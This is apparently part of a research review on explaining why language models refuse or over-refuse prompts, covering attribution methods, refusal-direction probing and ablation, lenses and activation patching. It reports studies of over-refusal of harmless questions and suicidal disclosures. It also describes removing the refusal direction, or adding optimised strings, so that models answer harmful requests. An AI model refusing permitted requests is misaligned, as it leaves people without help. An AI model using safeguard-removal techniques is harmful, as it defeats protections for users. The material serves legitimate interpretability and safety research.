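In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) used this approach on the sum "3+2=". They put one of seven instructions, or none, before the sum, along with any subset of ten solved examples, five of which were wrong, making 8,192 prompts. A regression without interactions explained 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. They tested every combination and computed the score from token probabilities, without sampling, so most of the remaining variation must come from interactions between parts of the prompt.

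Lauziere and colleagues' design also helps when some combinations of features make no sense. The earlier table of matched prompts changes three features in only one of their six possible orders. Shapley values would need all eight combinations, including a letter instruction without options. Their design treats mutually exclusive texts as versions of one part and averages each version's effect only over the prompts in which it can occur. Here, the versions could be "no options", "options" and "options with letter instruction".

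An average over combinations, such as a Shapley value, can hide effects in opposite directions. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to a model to make it an agent. On HotpotQA questions, scored from 0 to 1, an instruction to reflect on each step had a Shapley value of only +0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the main run, adding this instruction to tool use alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.212, but adding it to tool use with structured reasoning raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. Over ten repeated runs, the score still fell in the first case, from 0.233 to 0.193, but rose by only 0.005 in the second. An interaction found in a single run therefore needs to be repeated before it is used to explain a model's behavior.

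In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the size of the change in the score was a better predictor of which actions would change than Shapley values were, with an AUROC of 0.849 compared with 0.813. Using both raised it to 0.868. None of these segment-level studies measured refusal, so they show how to do the analysis but not how large the effects on refusal would be.

### Following the gradient

Exact Shapley values for 40 tokens are out of reach, but open-weight models offer a shortcut. Each token enters the first layer as a vector, its embedding $e_i$. The gradient of the refusal score $S$ with respect to this vector describes how the score responds to a small change in it. Gradient times input multiplies the two and adds up the result over the vector's entries:

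$$g_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}$$

One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give a score for every token.

The gradient only describes small changes, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the rise. A refusal probability close to 1 behaves similarly. If a prompt contains several cues that are each enough to cause a refusal, a small change to any one of them hardly affects the probability, and all of them can look irrelevant.

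Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose, follows the score along a path instead. The analyst chooses a baseline input $e'$, often a vector of zeros for each token, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$IG_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a program computes the gradient at points along the line, averages the results and multiplies by the distance travelled. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, the full rise. The scores of all tokens sum to $S(e) - S(e')$, so the analyst can add them up by segment. If the sum is far from this difference, the calculation needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues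 report that it usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Two methods can account for the whole change in a refusal score and still divide it differently. Suppose the score equals the weaker of two cues, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the cues rise from zero to $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller cue along the whole path. Shapley values give each cue half, because neither raises the score alone. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function as an example and call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

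| Method | Model runs for a prompt with $n$ parts | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one part at a time | $n+1$ | Text output |
| Gradient times input | One forward and one backward pass | Model weights |
| Integrated gradients | About 20 to 300 forward and backward passes | Model weights |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | Text output |

Sampling each prompt more than once multiplies the number of answers needed. With four segments, 100 requests and ten answers per prompt, exact Shapley values require 16,000 answers. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP tests only a sample of the combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. An analyst can also screen the parts first. With 16 parts, Liao and colleagues used 193 prompts to pick eight for closer study, and this kept 87.8% of the unauthorised parts they were looking for.

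### Trigger words in harmless questions

Three studies from 2025 applied these methods to over-refusal, all at the level of words or tokens. Yuan and colleagues compared methods on XSB, where each prompt comes with a list of words likely to cause a refusal. They checked whether the tokens each method highlighted for Llama-3.1-8B matched the listed words. Accuracy was 0.82 for SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, 0.76 for integrated gradients and 0.71 for feature ablation, which removes or masks one token at a time.

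These figures measure agreement with annotators, not faithfulness, which is the degree to which the highlighted words caused the refusal. Suppose an annotator marks only "kill" in the process question, but the model would answer if either "kill" or "won't stop" were removed. A method that correctly highlighted both would then score lower than one that highlighted only "kill". The annotations also cover only the request, so a method gets no credit for tracing a refusal to the system prompt. Yuan and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the accuracies and do not state the baseline they used for integrated gradients, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

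Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing cause. Software rephrased the prompts to avoid the words SHAP had flagged, and Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with safe prompts rose from 91.6% to 98.7%. This fits the idea that the flagged words mattered. However, rephrasing also changes the rest of the sentence, and the experiment did not compare these prompts with ones rephrased to avoid words SHAP had not flagged.

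Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, swapped the words suspected of triggering refusals. Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for the recipe of "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", but answered when "bold" and "burst" replaced "dangerous" and "explode". Those two words had the largest gradients in the original request. After the swap, harmless words such as "recipe" and "cake" stood out. The model also refused a question about how to "bomb" a test at school, but answered when "fail" replaced "bomb". Wu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal comes mainly from shortcut learning, in which a model relies on conspicuous words and neglects their context.

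The swaps are stronger evidence than the gradients because they show that the answer changes with the words. But the cake example changes two words at once, so it doesn't show whether either change alone would be enough. A 2×2 design would settle that by testing each change separately. Wu and colleagues also used a system prompt that encourages refusal and sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, so a single pair of answers could differ by chance. Their gradient measure is the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative, so it indicates how strongly the refusal score responds to a word but not whether the word raises or lowers refusal.

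Wu and colleagues also extracted the three highest-scoring tokens from each prompt in their datasets, and words such as "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud" topped the list. But they had generated the prompts partly by inserting sensitive words, and had kept the versions that Llama-3.1-8B was most likely to refuse. This makes the list less informative, because it will contain many of the words they inserted.

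Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, looked for trigger words in 25 models. For each model, they trained a small classifier based on DeBERTa to predict which requests the model would refuse, and applied integrated gradients to the classifier. They then divided each token's score by its frequency in English:

$$\mathrm{AdjIG}_i = \frac{\mathrm{IG}_i}{\mathrm{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}}, \qquad \beta = 1$$

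Models from the same family tended to share trigger tokens. For example, Qwen and Gemma models often reacted to "sneak" and the word ending "ians". Llama models had more varied triggers. Tokens related to theft or insults ranked high across families.

These scores explain the classifiers, which can predict a model's refusals from words that don't cause them. The frequency adjustment also changes the ranking, so a token with a score of 0.30 drops below one with a score of 0.05 if it is ten times as common. This helps filter out words like "the", but it would also hide common words such as "answer" and "only", which matter in instructions about format. After the adjustment, the scores no longer sum to the change in the output.

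The focus on keywords may be partly a product of the method. *DMDIntel* (2026) tested integrated gradients on hate speech and found that it often picked out a narrow set of toxic words and missed less explicit words that were important in context. If the same is true of refusal, the method may attribute a refusal to "kill" even when the rest of the question also contributed.

### Baselines and broken text

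Every attribution compares the prompt with a baseline, and the result depends on which baseline is used. Suppose a prompt with a safety reminder has a refusal probability of 0.50. Deleting the reminder lowers it to 0.20, but replacing the reminder with a neutral sentence of equal length lowers it only to 0.35. The reminder's contribution is then either 0.30 or 0.15. The 0.30 includes the effect of having any extra sentence there, while the 0.15 isolates what this particular sentence adds. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of baseline can also change which attribution method performs best in deletion and insertion tests.

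Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score close to zero, so that the attributions explain the output itself. The process question in the Shapley example does not meet this condition, because its refusal probability is 0.60 without additions. The values of −0.35 and +0.25 explain the change from 0.60 to 0.50, but they do not explain why the model refuses the bare question so often.

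Deleting text can also produce a prompt that nobody would write. Without "a process that won't stop", the running example becomes "How do I kill?" A higher refusal rate for this fragment might mean that the deleted words had made refusal less likely, or that the fragment is a new and more worrying request. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar concern about images, where a score may drop simply because the training data contained nothing like the altered picture. They see the same risk in Shapley values, which require many unusual combinations of inputs.

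*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) removed three parts of a prompt in turn and counted how often the answer to a jigsaw-puzzle problem changed. One part gave the size of the puzzle and the speed of the people working on it. The problem has no solution without these numbers, but four of five sampled answers stayed the same, so the part scored only 0.20. The model probably guessed, and its usual guess happened to be the right answer to the original problem, so the low score doesn't show that the numbers hardly matter. Replacing a part with neutral text, as *Learning from Prompt itself* does, avoids some broken sentences but would not have restored the missing numbers. When attributing a refusal, the analyst should read the altered prompts and drop those that no longer make the same request.

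### Template tokens and order

Template tokens are even harder to remove. Without the end-of-turn marker after the question, the assistant header becomes part of the user's message. Without the header, the model may continue the user's text instead of answering it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tested attributions by removing input tokens but never removed special tokens. This keeps the template intact but provides no evidence about what the special tokens contribute.

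It is often better to replace part of a prompt with another valid form. Liao and colleagues changed only the label that marked a competing statement's source as trusted or untrusted. The statement reduced the score of the correct action by 1.15 log-odds more with the "trusted" label than with the "untrusted" one. Because everything else stayed the same, the label must have caused the difference. Someone studying refusals can do the same with roles, for example by placing the same instruction first in the system turn and then in the user turn.

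The orders in the Shapley calculation are the orders in which the analyst adds parts to the comparison, while each part keeps its place in the prompt. An instruction's Shapley value therefore doesn't measure the effect of moving the instruction from before the question to after it. Such a move can matter, as it did for the image-and-text models described earlier. To include position in an attribution, the analyst can treat "before the question" and "after the question" as two versions of the same part.

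### Attention weights

Attention weights look like a ready-made attribution, because the model computes them anyway and they sum to 1 over the tokens. For one attention head, the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how much token $i$ takes from token $j$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, u_j$$

Here $o_i$ is what the head adds to the hidden state of token $i$, and $u_j$ is a vector that the head computes from the hidden state of token $j$. Each token's effect on refusal depends on both its weight and its vector. Suppose that at the last token of the prompt, a head gives "kill" a weight of 0.6 and "process" a weight of 0.1. With a weight of 1, the vector from "kill" would raise the refusal score by 0.1 and the vector from "process" would lower it by 2.0. Their contributions are therefore +0.06 and −0.20. "Process" has the larger effect despite its smaller weight, and it makes refusal less likely.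 Attention weights can't show that an effect is negative, because the weights themselves are never negative.

In later layers, it is also unclear which word a weight refers to. By then, the hidden state of "process" contains information from "kill" and the other words before it, so a large weight on that position may reflect any of them. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by combining the weights across layers, but it still ignores the vectors that the weights multiply.

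Attention therefore needs the same testing as any other attribution. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* compares last-layer attention, average attention and attention rollout with gradient methods on Llama-3.1-8B. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds a random ranking to such a comparison, as a minimum that any useful method should beat. Readers also need to check what a study measured when it refers to attention. Wu and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B "attends" to sensitive keywords, but their evidence is the size of gradients, which does not measure the model's attention weights.

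## Probing hidden states for a refusal signal

Attribution can trace a refusal to the word "kill" or to a safety reminder, but it doesn't show how the model processes that text internally. With an open-weight model, an analyst can look for a pattern that separates the hidden states of refused prompts from those of answered ones, then check whether changing a prompt's format shifts its hidden states toward one group or the other.

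### The procedure

1. Collect prompts and label each one, either by the request (harmful or harmless) or by the output (refused or answered).
2. Run the model on every prompt and save the hidden state of one chosen token at each layer.
3. Use part of the prompts to find a direction that separates the two groups.
4. Choose the layer on a second part.
5. Keep the direction and the layer fixed, and apply them to matched prompts that played no role in the earlier steps.

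The choice of token affects the result, and most studies read one at or near the end of the prompt.

There are two common ways to find the direction. A linear probe, often a logistic regression, learns a weight for each coordinate of the hidden state $h$ and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The difference of means needs no training. It subtracts the average state of the answered prompts from the average state of the refused ones, and dividing the result by its length gives a unit direction:

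$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

A trained linear probe and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, and the groups differ by 2 on average in the first and not at all in the second. Within each group, the coordinates are normally distributed with a variance of 1 each and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is then (2, 0), but the best linear classifier weights the coordinates in proportion to (1, −0.8), because the second coordinate lets it subtract some of the shared variation from the first. The negative weight doesn't mean that the second coordinate lowers refusal. A trained probe is therefore better for predicting refusals, and the difference of means is better for describing how the groups differ.

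A trained probe also overfits more easily. A hidden state has thousands of coordinates, so a linear classifier can separate 64 prompts almost perfectly even if their labels are random. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore uninformative. The analyst needs to test the probe on new requests and keep all versions of a request together in either the training set or the test set. For example, if "How do I kill a process that won't stop?" is in the training set, its paraphrases should be there too.

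With the difference of means, 64 prompts seem to be enough to estimate a direction reliably. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeatedly drew 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones from the same category. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. However, a reliably estimated direction can still represent something other than refusal.

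The layer must be chosen on separate data because testing many layers on the matched prompts makes a false positive likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 81% ($1 - 0.95^{32}$). Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real chance is lower, but still above 5%. Arditi and colleagues used a validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose the layer and token position whose direction most affected refusal without changing answers to harmless prompts much. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may do little more than change the probability of words such as "I" that open a refusal.

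### Two ways to label the prompts

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | A request for help with fraud, declined | A request for help with fraud, answered |
| **Harmless request** | "How do I kill a process that won't stop?", declined | "How do I kill a process that won't stop?", answered |

Labelling by request compares the rows of this table, and labelling by output compares the columns. If the data contain only harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers, both labellings produce the same direction, which could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

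This problem affects the original refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues labelled prompts by whether the request was harmful, and removed validation and test prompts that did not fit the expected pattern, such as harmless instructions that the model was likely to refuse. They acknowledge that their direction could represent "harm" or "danger". Epifantsev and colleagues instead labelled prompts from BeaverTails, a safety research dataset, by whether the model refused. This is more relevant to why a model refuses, but refused prompts are usually also more harmful than answered ones, so the direction may still combine harm and refusal. For over-refusal, the most informative comparison is within the bottom row, between harmless requests that the model refuses and harmless requests that it answers.

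A model's hidden states can contain information that a request is harmful even when the model doesn't refuse it. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that a linear probe could often still identify harmful requests in languages where the models frequently answered them.

Matched prompts contain the same request, so its harmfulness label is the same in each format. A probe trained on harmfulness can show whether the model also represents the request the same way. A probe trained on outputs can show whether the hidden state resembles those that come before refusals. Suppose the process question gets a high harmfulness score in both formats, but the model refuses it in only one. The model would then seem to misclassify the question as harmful in both formats, with the format affecting a later step. If the harmfulness score were instead lower in the format the model answered,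 that format may have helped the model classify the question correctly.

### Projection and cosine similarity

Once the direction is fixed, there are two common ways to measure how strongly a hidden state expresses it:

$$\text{projection} = \hat{r} \cdot h, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\hat{r} \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The projection measures how far the state extends along the direction. Cosine similarity divides this by the length of the state, so it also depends on the state's components in other directions.

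A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Let the mean state of refused prompts be (2, 1) and the mean state of answered prompts (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the unit direction is (1, 0), and the midpoint between the groups has a projection of 1. Now suppose that the process question produces the state (1.6, 0.5) as a plain question and (1.6, 4.0) with an instruction about the answer's format:

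| Format | State | Projection | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | (1.6, 0.5) | 1.6 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| With format instruction | (1.6, 4.0) | 1.6 | 4.31 | 0.37 |

Both states are on the refused side of the midpoint and have equal refusal components, but the cosine similarity falls from 0.95 to 0.37 because the instruction added a large component in another direction. An analyst looking only at cosine similarity might conclude that the instruction weakened the refusal signal. Conversely, doubling a state to (3.2, 1.0) doubles its projection but leaves its cosine similarity at 0.95.

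Cosine similarity still matters because most current chat models rescale each hidden state to a standard size before a layer processes it. After rescaling, the refusal component of the second state is much smaller than that of the first, so later layers may respond to it less. The fall in cosine similarity could then help explain a change in the answer, but the cause would be the additional information in the state, which makes the refusal component a smaller share of the whole. Epifantsev and colleagues measure cosine similarity, so a lower value for multiple-choice prompts in their data could reflect either a weaker refusal component or more of other information. Reporting the projection and the length of the state as well would distinguish the two.

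A format can also shift the projection of every prompt, including requests the model never refuses, so the analyst should measure the shift on clearly harmless requests too. It also helps to test whether the shift predicts which answers change. In the earlier invented comparison of 100 requests, 22 moved from refusal to answer and 8 moved from answer to refusal. If the direction is relevant to the change, the projection should fall more for the 22 than for the other requests, and it should rise, or at least fall less, for the 8.

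### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues introduced this form of the refusal direction, computing it for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They studied 13 models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. They also removed the component along the direction from the hidden states while the models processed 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but refused far fewer with the component removed.

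The models remained capable after the direction was removed. Their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, although accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell consistently. The researchers conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The addition test supports sufficiency quite directly. Necessity is a stronger claim, and their own results suggest that it depends on the structure of the prompt. On another set of harmful requests, Llama 2 7B with the direction removed gave harmful answers in 79.9% of cases without a system prompt, but in only 22.6% with its default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the rates were similar, at 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with one. The system prompt therefore seems to sustain refusals in Llama 2 even after the direction is removed.

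Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to compare versions of the same prompt. They took 128 instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each in three versions: alone, with an added string that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusal, and with a random string of the same length. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction stayed high with the random string but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the optimised one. The result with the random string shows that added length alone does not cause the fall, but the experiment covers only one optimised string and one small model.

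### One direction or many?

More than one direction may control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for additional directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. They used gradients instead of averaging hidden states, adjusting a direction until adding it caused refusals, removing it prevented them, and removing it left answers to harmless requests almost unchanged.

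They then searched for several such directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other, such that any mixture with non-negative weights also controls refusal. These mixtures form a cone:

$$\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models, but more of the sampled directions had weak effects as the number of dimensions grew. In the Qwen family, the effects weakened faster in smaller models.

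A cone by itself is weak evidence for several mechanisms. If refusal depended on a single direction halfway between the orthogonal directions $b_1$ and $b_2$, each would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, so adding either would push the state towards refusal. Orthogonal directions can also influence each other through later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction orthogonal to the difference of means, and removing either of the two weakened the other in later layers.

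The researchers therefore used a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the hidden states at any layer. Several directions that came close to this standard still affected refusal more than random directions did, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together affected refusal more. This is better evidence that refusal has several partly separate controls, but all the searches used the same target answers, which the researchers had generated by intervening on the difference-of-means direction. They note that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

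Wollschläger and colleagues showed that text in a prompt can affect such a direction by optimising added strings to suppress one of the independent directions. It's unclear whether an ordinary change of format ever does the same.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computes 11 directions from sets of prompts that a model might refuse for different reasons. The sets include harmful requests, incomplete requests, requests that treat the model as a person and harmless questions that look dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions from different sets was typically 0.4 to 0.6, compared with about 0.96 to 0.99 within a category. The directions are clearly different, but the sets also differ in topic, which would produce some difference even if the model had a single refusal mechanism.

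Despite these differences, adding the directions had similar effects. The test set contained equal numbers of prompts that the model should refuse and harmless prompts, and the unmodified model refused half of each. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the first group and 93% to 100% of the second. No direction made the model better at telling the groups apart. In the other models, the direction for incomplete requests was an exception, with a weaker effect in Llama 3 and refusal rates of 50% and 47% in Qwen 7B. Rates close to 100% leave little room for differences, so the comparison at lower strengths is more informative, and both refusal rates rose together there too.

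Different directions can act alike if they share a component. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared refusal component and a category-specific one, with all components equal in length and at right angles to one another. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding any direction adds the shared component, but removing one direction from a state that belongs to another category removes only half of that component. Removing the average of all 11 directions would remove all of it.

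The removal results broadly fit this picture. Removing the study's mixed direction, computed from prompts in all 11 sets, turned 87.1% of Qwen's refusals into other replies, 69.5% of Llama's and 81.1% of Gemma's. Removing the direction computed from general harmful requests did so for only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing the harmful-request direction makes safety refusals collapse, unless the pool contained few safety refusals. They also contrast with the large effects in the original work on the refusal direction, so the size of the shared component remains uncertain.

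The category-specific components may affect the wording of a refusal. When the researchers added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited the limits of an AI system. When they added the direction for general harmful requests, all of them cited safety or ethics. In Llama and Qwen, the first direction also produced mostly safety refusals, so the link between direction and wording varies by model. The evidence comes from only 25 prompts per direction.

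The evidence therefore suggests that many directions can push a model towards refusal in much the same way, which makes refusal look one-dimensional if we only observe outputs. But the hidden states contain several components related to refusal, and a direction computed from one kind of prompt can miss those that matter for another. If a format lowers refusal without changing the projection on a generic harmful-request direction, the format may act through a component that this direction doesn't capture. Computing a second direction from over-refused questions would help check this.

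The same direction can also matter more in one prompt structure than in another. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared conversational refusals with tool-use refusals on the same prompts. The researchers gradually removed a refusal direction. In every model where both kinds of refusal eventually broke down, tool-use refusals did so first. This also held for most individual prompts that the model had initially refused in both settings. Tool-use refusals may start closer to the point where the model changes its answer, or they may have less support from other components.

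### Predicting refusals of suicidal disclosures

A direction is more useful if it can predict refusals of prompts unlike those used to compute it. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested this on social-media posts in which people disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Such a post is usually a request for support, so a refusal can leave someone in distress without a response. The researchers computed a direction for each of six open-weight models from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. They used each post's projection onto this direction to predict whether the model would refuse it.

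On new harmful and harmless instructions, the directions had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, but they were less accurate at predicting refusals of disclosures. In the table below, the first figure covers all refusals, including replies that only refer the person elsewhere or offer generic sympathy, and the second covers only explicit refusals. A dash means the model refused fewer than 20 posts.

| Model | Reddit posts | Posts from a self-harm dataset | Posts from X |
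|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.74 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-27B | – | 0.90 / 0.94 | – |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.83 / – | 0.49 / – | – |

The gap between the two tests reflects their different labels. Harmful instructions are easy to tell from ordinary ones, partly because their topics differ. Predicting which of many similar disclosures a model will refuse requires information more specific to refusal, and in most cases the directions contain some of it. They predict explicit refusals better than indirect ones. The value of 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b is no better than guessing, but with only 20 refusals the standard error is about 0.065, so a weak relationship remains possible.

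Removing the direction provided evidence that it plays a causal role in refusal. On a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many refusals, Phi-4-mini's explicit refusal rate fell from 19.7% to 0.5% and Llama's from 18.6% to zero. Removing a random direction lowered the rates only to 17.2% and 15.2%.

The study also tested a structural change, a set of instructions that clinicians helped write. The instructions tell the model to acknowledge the person's distress, ask about their safety and point them to appropriate support. With these instructions, Phi-4-mini's overall refusal rate on the full set of Reddit posts fell from 21.5% to 10.7%, and Llama's fell from 12.9% to 1.4%. Adding labels that described the post's content reduced both rates below 1%.

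In both models, guidance lowered the projection on the refusal direction as well. The fall was about 2 to 4 standard deviations in Phi-4-mini and 0.9 to 2.8 in Llama, depending on the layer and the dataset. To test whether this shift caused the drop in refusal, Goel and colleagues subtracted its average from the hidden states for the unguided prompt and added it back for the guided one. For the Reddit sample, where the guided prompt also included the labels, the overall refusal rates were:

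| Prompt and intervention | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| Unguided, shift subtracted | 15.2% | 14.9% |
| Guided | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Guided, shift added back | 10.5% | 0.5% |

In Phi-4-mini, subtracting the shift reproduced 60% of the drop in refusal, but adding it back reversed only 26%. Random shifts of the same size did not have these effects. The shift's direction therefore seems to account for part of the guidance's effect, although how much is unclear. On the other two datasets, adding the shift back raised refusal above the unguided rate, for example to 47.0%, compared with 37.4% without guidance.

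Guidance also lowered both the projection and the refusal rate in Llama, but the experiment does not show that one caused the other. Random shifts lowered refusal about as much as the guidance-related shift did, and adding the guidance-related shift back had no effect.

Guidance also improved the quality of the replies. A model judge checked them for 29 possible flaws, such as missing signs of danger or giving wrong information. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Phi-4-mini without adding guidance, the share of replies with at least one flaw rose from 44.7% to 71.4%. With guidance, the share was 2.9%, and it was still only 3.7% after they added the shift back and refusals increased. So even in the model where the refusal direction explains part of the change in refusals, it doesn't explain why the guided answers were better.

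## Tracing the decision through layers, heads and features

Explaining why a change of format changes the answer requires more than a refusal direction. An analyst also has to find the layers and tokens where the runs on the two formats diverge, and the components that turn this divergence into a different answer.

### Reading a prediction at every layer

The logit lens takes a model's final step, which turns the last layer's hidden state into next-token scores, and applies it to a state from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

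$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{Unembed}(h^{(l)})$$

The result is one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry. Applying the lens to the last post-instruction token at every layer shows at what depth a refusal opening such as "I" becomes likely. For the process question, the probabilities of "I" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | Plain question | With options and a letter instruction |
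|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

The two formats diverge after layer 16, so the analyst would look for the effect of the added text between layers 16 and 24. Because the letter instruction can make "I" less probable just by favouring the answer letters, it helps to compare the logit of "I" with that of an ordinary opening such as "To", which the instruction should also suppress.

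Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens is often unreliable. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older open models, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read. At the end of a chat template, that token could be a line break. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some tokens over others. One reason is that a model can represent the same information differently at different layers. Another is that later layers may add something to every state, which the lens leaves out.

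The tuned lens corrects for both:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{Unembed}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ converts the state into the form that the final step takes as input, and the vector $b_l$ approximates what the later layers add on average. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays fixed. A lens trained on a base model can also work on a chat model derived from it. On a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on the chat model Vicuna 13B as one trained on Vicuna itself.

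A tuned lens can show a refusal too early because it is trained to match the model's final output. If hidden states about violence usually lead to the output "I", the lens may learn to predict "I" at a layer where the model has only represented the topic. Belrose and colleagues ablated the directions that most affected the lens and found that these tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This supports the lens in general, but an analyst still has to intervene to show that a particular layer matters for a particular refusal.

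MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a newer tool that Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. The lens identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words by measuring the causal effect of its activations on later outputs, averaged over many contexts. The effect in a single prompt can differ from that average.

### Activation patching

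Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. For two matched prompts, one refused and one answered, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on both prompts, save the hidden states and record the refusal scores. The refused prompt is the donor and the answered one is the recipient.
2. Run the recipient again, but overwrite the state of one token at one layer with the donor's state.
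3. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual, and record the new score.
4. Calculate the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{recipient}}}$$

A common score is a logit difference, such as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". Suppose this is 3 for the donor, −1 for the recipient and 1 after the patch. The recovery is then

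$$\frac{1-(-1)}{3-(-1)} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

A recovery of 0.5 can be enough to change the answer. In the original recipient run, "Sure" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Sorry" ($e^1 \approx 2.7$), and after the patch, "Sorry" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Sure". Recoveries from different states don't add up to 1, because each layer adds to the state it receives. A token's state at layer 11 contains most of its state at layer 10, so patching either one alone may give a recovery of 0.8.

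*Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat* used this score to compare 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object the user wanted to make. Copying states from the harmful runs into the harmless ones raised the refusal score in three places. Two of these effects were bound to occur, because patching the object's token in early layers swaps one object for the other, and patching the final token in late layers swaps the output. The researchers did not expect the third effect, at a template token in layers 5 to 15. With that state patched, the model refused while still referring to the harmless object, such as a pie. Patching the outputs of just six attention heads at this token also produced something like a refusal, and doubling their contribution made it more explicit. In preliminary tests with other prompt templates, four such heads appeared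 every time.

The result of a patch also depends on its direction. Copying a state from the refused run into the answered run tests whether the state is enough to cause refusal, while the reverse patch tests whether the refusal depends on that state. Suppose the reverse patch lowers the score only from 3 to 2.5, a recovery of 0.125. The state could then cause a refusal by itself, but the refusal would hardly depend on it, probably because other states carry the same information.

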